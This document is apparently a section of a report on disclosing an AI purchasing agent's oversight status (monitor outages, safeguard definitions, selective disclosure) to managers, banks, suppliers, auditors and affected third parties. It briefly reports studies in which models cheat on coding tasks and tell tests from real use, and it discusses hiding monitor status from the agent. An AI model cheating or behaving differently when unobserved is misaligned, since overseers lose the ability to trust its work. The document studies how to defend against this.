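The purchasing agent's log records what the company buys, from whom and at what price. Oversight records could also show whether the manager slept through an alert, how many seconds she spends on each approval, and how many planted errors she missed. Her employer might collect these figures to test the approval gate and later use them to judge her. Shi and DiFranzo list "overbroad logging" among the ways that accountability can fail, but only 9 of the 63 sources they reviewed clearly addressed privacy or surveillance.

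A safeguard's status reveals much less than a log of the agent's actions. An entry such as "Monitor off, 02:00 to 05:00" contains no names or prices, and a bank can act on it without reading any emails. Counts need more care, because if a company published how many payments its agent made each day, a competitor could track how its business was doing.

Somebody still has to keep the detailed logs, or nobody could check the status later. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records each party can see and in how much detail. A party might get only totals, records without names, or full records. It might be allowed to search all of them, run only approved searches, or request individual records by giving a compelling reason for each. The company's auditor, for example, could start with records of the year's 120 unmonitored actions, out of about 350,000 actions in total, with names removed.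 If one payment looked wrong, the auditor could ask for the payee's name, and an independent person could decide whether the auditor's reason was good enough.

Adding random noise can make totals safer. Chan and colleagues mention this method, called differential privacy, as an option. It would work for an industry-wide total of failed monitors, but not well for one company with two gaps a year, because noise large enough to hide one gap would make the total useless.

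Demands for visibility can also concentrate power. Suppose most banks accepted payments only from agents whose providers they had certified. Chan and colleagues point out that users would face strong pressure to choose those providers, even if the providers logged far too much or served some users badly, such as speakers of less common languages. Monitoring cloud companies' customers raises a similar concern. A few companies dominate the market, so monitoring all their customers would mean monitoring much of society.

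To reduce this risk, Chan and colleagues propose voluntary standards, supported by free tools that help small operators comply. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues web certificates automatically and for free. Service providers could also limit their demands to high-risk activities. The invented company's bank might ask for a signed review only for payments over $1,000, and accept one from any provider whose signature it can check.

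### When an honest report costs money

A company that reports a failed monitor may lose orders or pay a penalty, while a company that hides the failure may lose nothing. Let *R* be the cost of reporting a gap, *q* the chance that a hidden gap comes to light, and *P* the cost to the company if it does. A company that considers only money will report the gap if

*R* < *q* × *P*

Suppose reporting a gap costs a company $2,000 in delayed orders and lost trust, and a hidden gap is discovered 5% of the time. The penalty for hiding the gap would have to exceed $40,000 to make reporting the less expensive choice. If independent records raised the chance of discovery to 20%, this threshold would fall to $10,000. If the company's partners responded to a prompt report by briefly holding payments instead of canceling orders, reporting might cost only $200, and a penalty of just over $4,000 would be enough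 even with a 5% chance of discovery. Raising the penalty for the failure itself would make an honest report more expensive, so the penalty for hiding the failure would have to rise too.

A company can also avoid a bad entry without lying, by loosening its definitions. The invented company's policy counts an action as monitored if the monitor reviews it within five minutes. If the company changed this to 12 hours, the monitor could review all 120 actions after 05:00, and the whole night would count as monitored. All six payments would have left before any review. The bank therefore needs to see the definition as well as the condition, and to get a dated notice when the definition changes. A shared industry definition would be safer, because no operator could rewrite it alone.

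A company can also avoid recording failures by testing less often, but it gains little if its partners treat an expired test at least as cautiously as a status of "off".

Rewards may work better than penalties for some companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that courts or regulators could consider visibility measures when deciding how far users who run their own agents are liable for harm. They compare this to US health-privacy rules, under which compliance can reduce fines. For oversight status, the credit should depend on independent records, or companies could earn it just by making claims. It should also have limits. The invented company might deserve credit for detecting the failure and telling its bank within a minute, but not reduced liability for the five payments it could have held afterward.

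### The agent as an audience

An agent may also be able to read its own status, for example in its instructions, a tool's reply or an email. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models could tell tests from real use at rates well above chance. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that one model cheated less on coding tasks when told that someone would review or record its work. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that merely telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference.

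This is enough reason to keep the status from the agent, because the agent rarely needs it. Telling the agent adds little protection and some risk. A well-behaved agent could take more care if it knew that its monitor was off, but the payment tool can hold payments whether or not the agent behaves well.

The company can instead give the agent rules, such as "Do not pay an invoice that has no matching order", and keep them the same whether the monitor is on or off. In Ghosh's experiments, a plain rule against the cheating worked at least as well as any mention of an observer. The model cheated on 1 of 60 tasks with the rule, compared with 22 without it and 6 to 8 with notices that mentioned an observer. These results come from one model and one kind of task, so they may not apply to purchasing. The company should not tell the agent that it is monitored when it is not, because a false statement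 in its instructions can cause other problems.

Separating the status from the agent takes some care in practice:

- The monitor sends its status directly to the payment tool, the manager and the bank. The agent can neither read this channel nor write to it.
- The payment tool gives the same reply, "Payment queued", whether it will send the money in a second or hold it until morning. The reply is true in both cases.
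- Notices to the bank and the suppliers give the night duty line as the contact. If a supplier replied to the agent's own address, the agent would read about the failure in its inbox.
- At the supplier, ordinary software checks the status that comes with an order. The supplier's sales agent receives only the result, such as "wait for a person".

The agent may still infer that something has changed, for instance from a supplier's complaint about a late payment. The separation reduces the risk but does not remove it, so the company still needs its tools to enforce the limits.

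### A view for each role

Shi and DiFranzo argue that one record rarely serves every audience. A full record can expose private data, and a short summary can leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend a separate view for each role, with every view tied to the same action identifier and underlying record. When the invented company corrects its entry for the 02:10 payment, the manager, the bank and the auditor should all see the correction under the same reference number. Otherwise the company could gradually give each of them a different account of the payment.

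People who never chose to deal with the agent are easiest to forget. Suppose one of the night's emails wrongly told a supplier that its driver had failed to deliver a box of paper, and the driver lost a day's pay. He cannot log in to the company's systems and may not know that an agent wrote the email. In Shi and DiFranzo's review, 30 of the 63 sources clearly showed effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action and get it reviewed.

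The table shows what each audience might see in the invented example.

| Audience | Fields shown | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Condition of every safeguard, actions affected, and controls to hold payments | None (02:31) | She can stop the agent |
| Bank | Monitor's condition and its definition, and any payments without a review | None (02:31) | It may still be able to stop the 02:10 payment |
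| Supplier | Whether anything reviewed its own orders, and a contact | Until payments are on hold (02:36) | It can wait before shipping, but could misuse wider news |
| Auditor | Full status history, software versions, permissions, approvals and overrides; names and email text on request | Until the audit, or sooner after a serious gap | The auditor has to check the company's claims, but can do much of this without names |
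| Driver | What the email said about him, that nothing reviewed it, who is responsible, and how to dispute it | Next working day, after a person has checked the email | He needs a correction, and has no use for the rest of the log |
| Public | Yearly totals by type of action, longest gap, and time taken to detect each failure | Up to a year | Customers can compare companies, and thieves learn nothing about tonight |
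| Purchasing agent | Its rules, and whether each action is queued or complete | None | It can do its work without knowing the monitor's condition |

The delays are judgment calls, and some companies would need different ones. If an agent controlled medical equipment, for example, the hospital would need to know about a failure immediately, even if the news might spread.

Letting the driver see the status is useful only if someone at the company can act on his complaint. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed records can take the place of accountability when nobody who reads them can repair the harm. The company should therefore name the person who reviews disputes and say what that person can do, such as writing to the supplier to withdraw the accusation. It must also keep the evidence long enough for the driver to discover the problem. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting retention periods by type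 of action and preserving selected records once a dispute begins. The company might delete ordinary emails after a year but keep this one until the dispute is over.

### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

Selective disclosure lets a company prove one field of a signed record while hiding the others. AP2 already uses it to hide the parts of a payment mandate that a recipient does not need. In a common method, the signer replaces each field with a hash of its name, its value and a long random number called a salt:

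*dᵢ* = *H*(saltᵢ ∥ nameᵢ ∥ valueᵢ)

The signer then signs the list of hashes. To reveal a field, the company sends the field's salt, name and value, and the recipient recalculates the hash and looks for it in the signed list. The salt matters because some fields have few possible values. A safeguard's condition has only four, so without a salt the bank could hash all four and see which one matched.

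This removes several of the conflicts above. The company can prove to its bank that the monitor reviewed a payment without revealing which model it uses, information a thief might want. It can prove that an authorized person approved an order without giving the manager's name. An auditor can confirm that every payment has a matching review before asking to see any supplier's prices.

Selective disclosure does not help when the sensitive fact is the one the recipient needs. The bank has to know that the monitor is off, and no method can prove this to the bank while keeping it secret from them. Hiding the field does not work either, because if the company normally reveals the monitor's condition and leaves it out one night, the bank will guess why.

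It can also make misreporting easier, because the company chooses what to reveal. A company could truthfully show "in force" and hide the field that limits the monitor to emails. The bank should therefore list the fields it requires and treat the monitor as "unknown" if any is missing. The list should include at least the condition, the actions covered, the definition and the expiry. A small company would need a contract or a law to stop a large bank from demanding every field.

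Nor can selective disclosure make a false record true, so it would not have exposed the wrong entry at 02:10.
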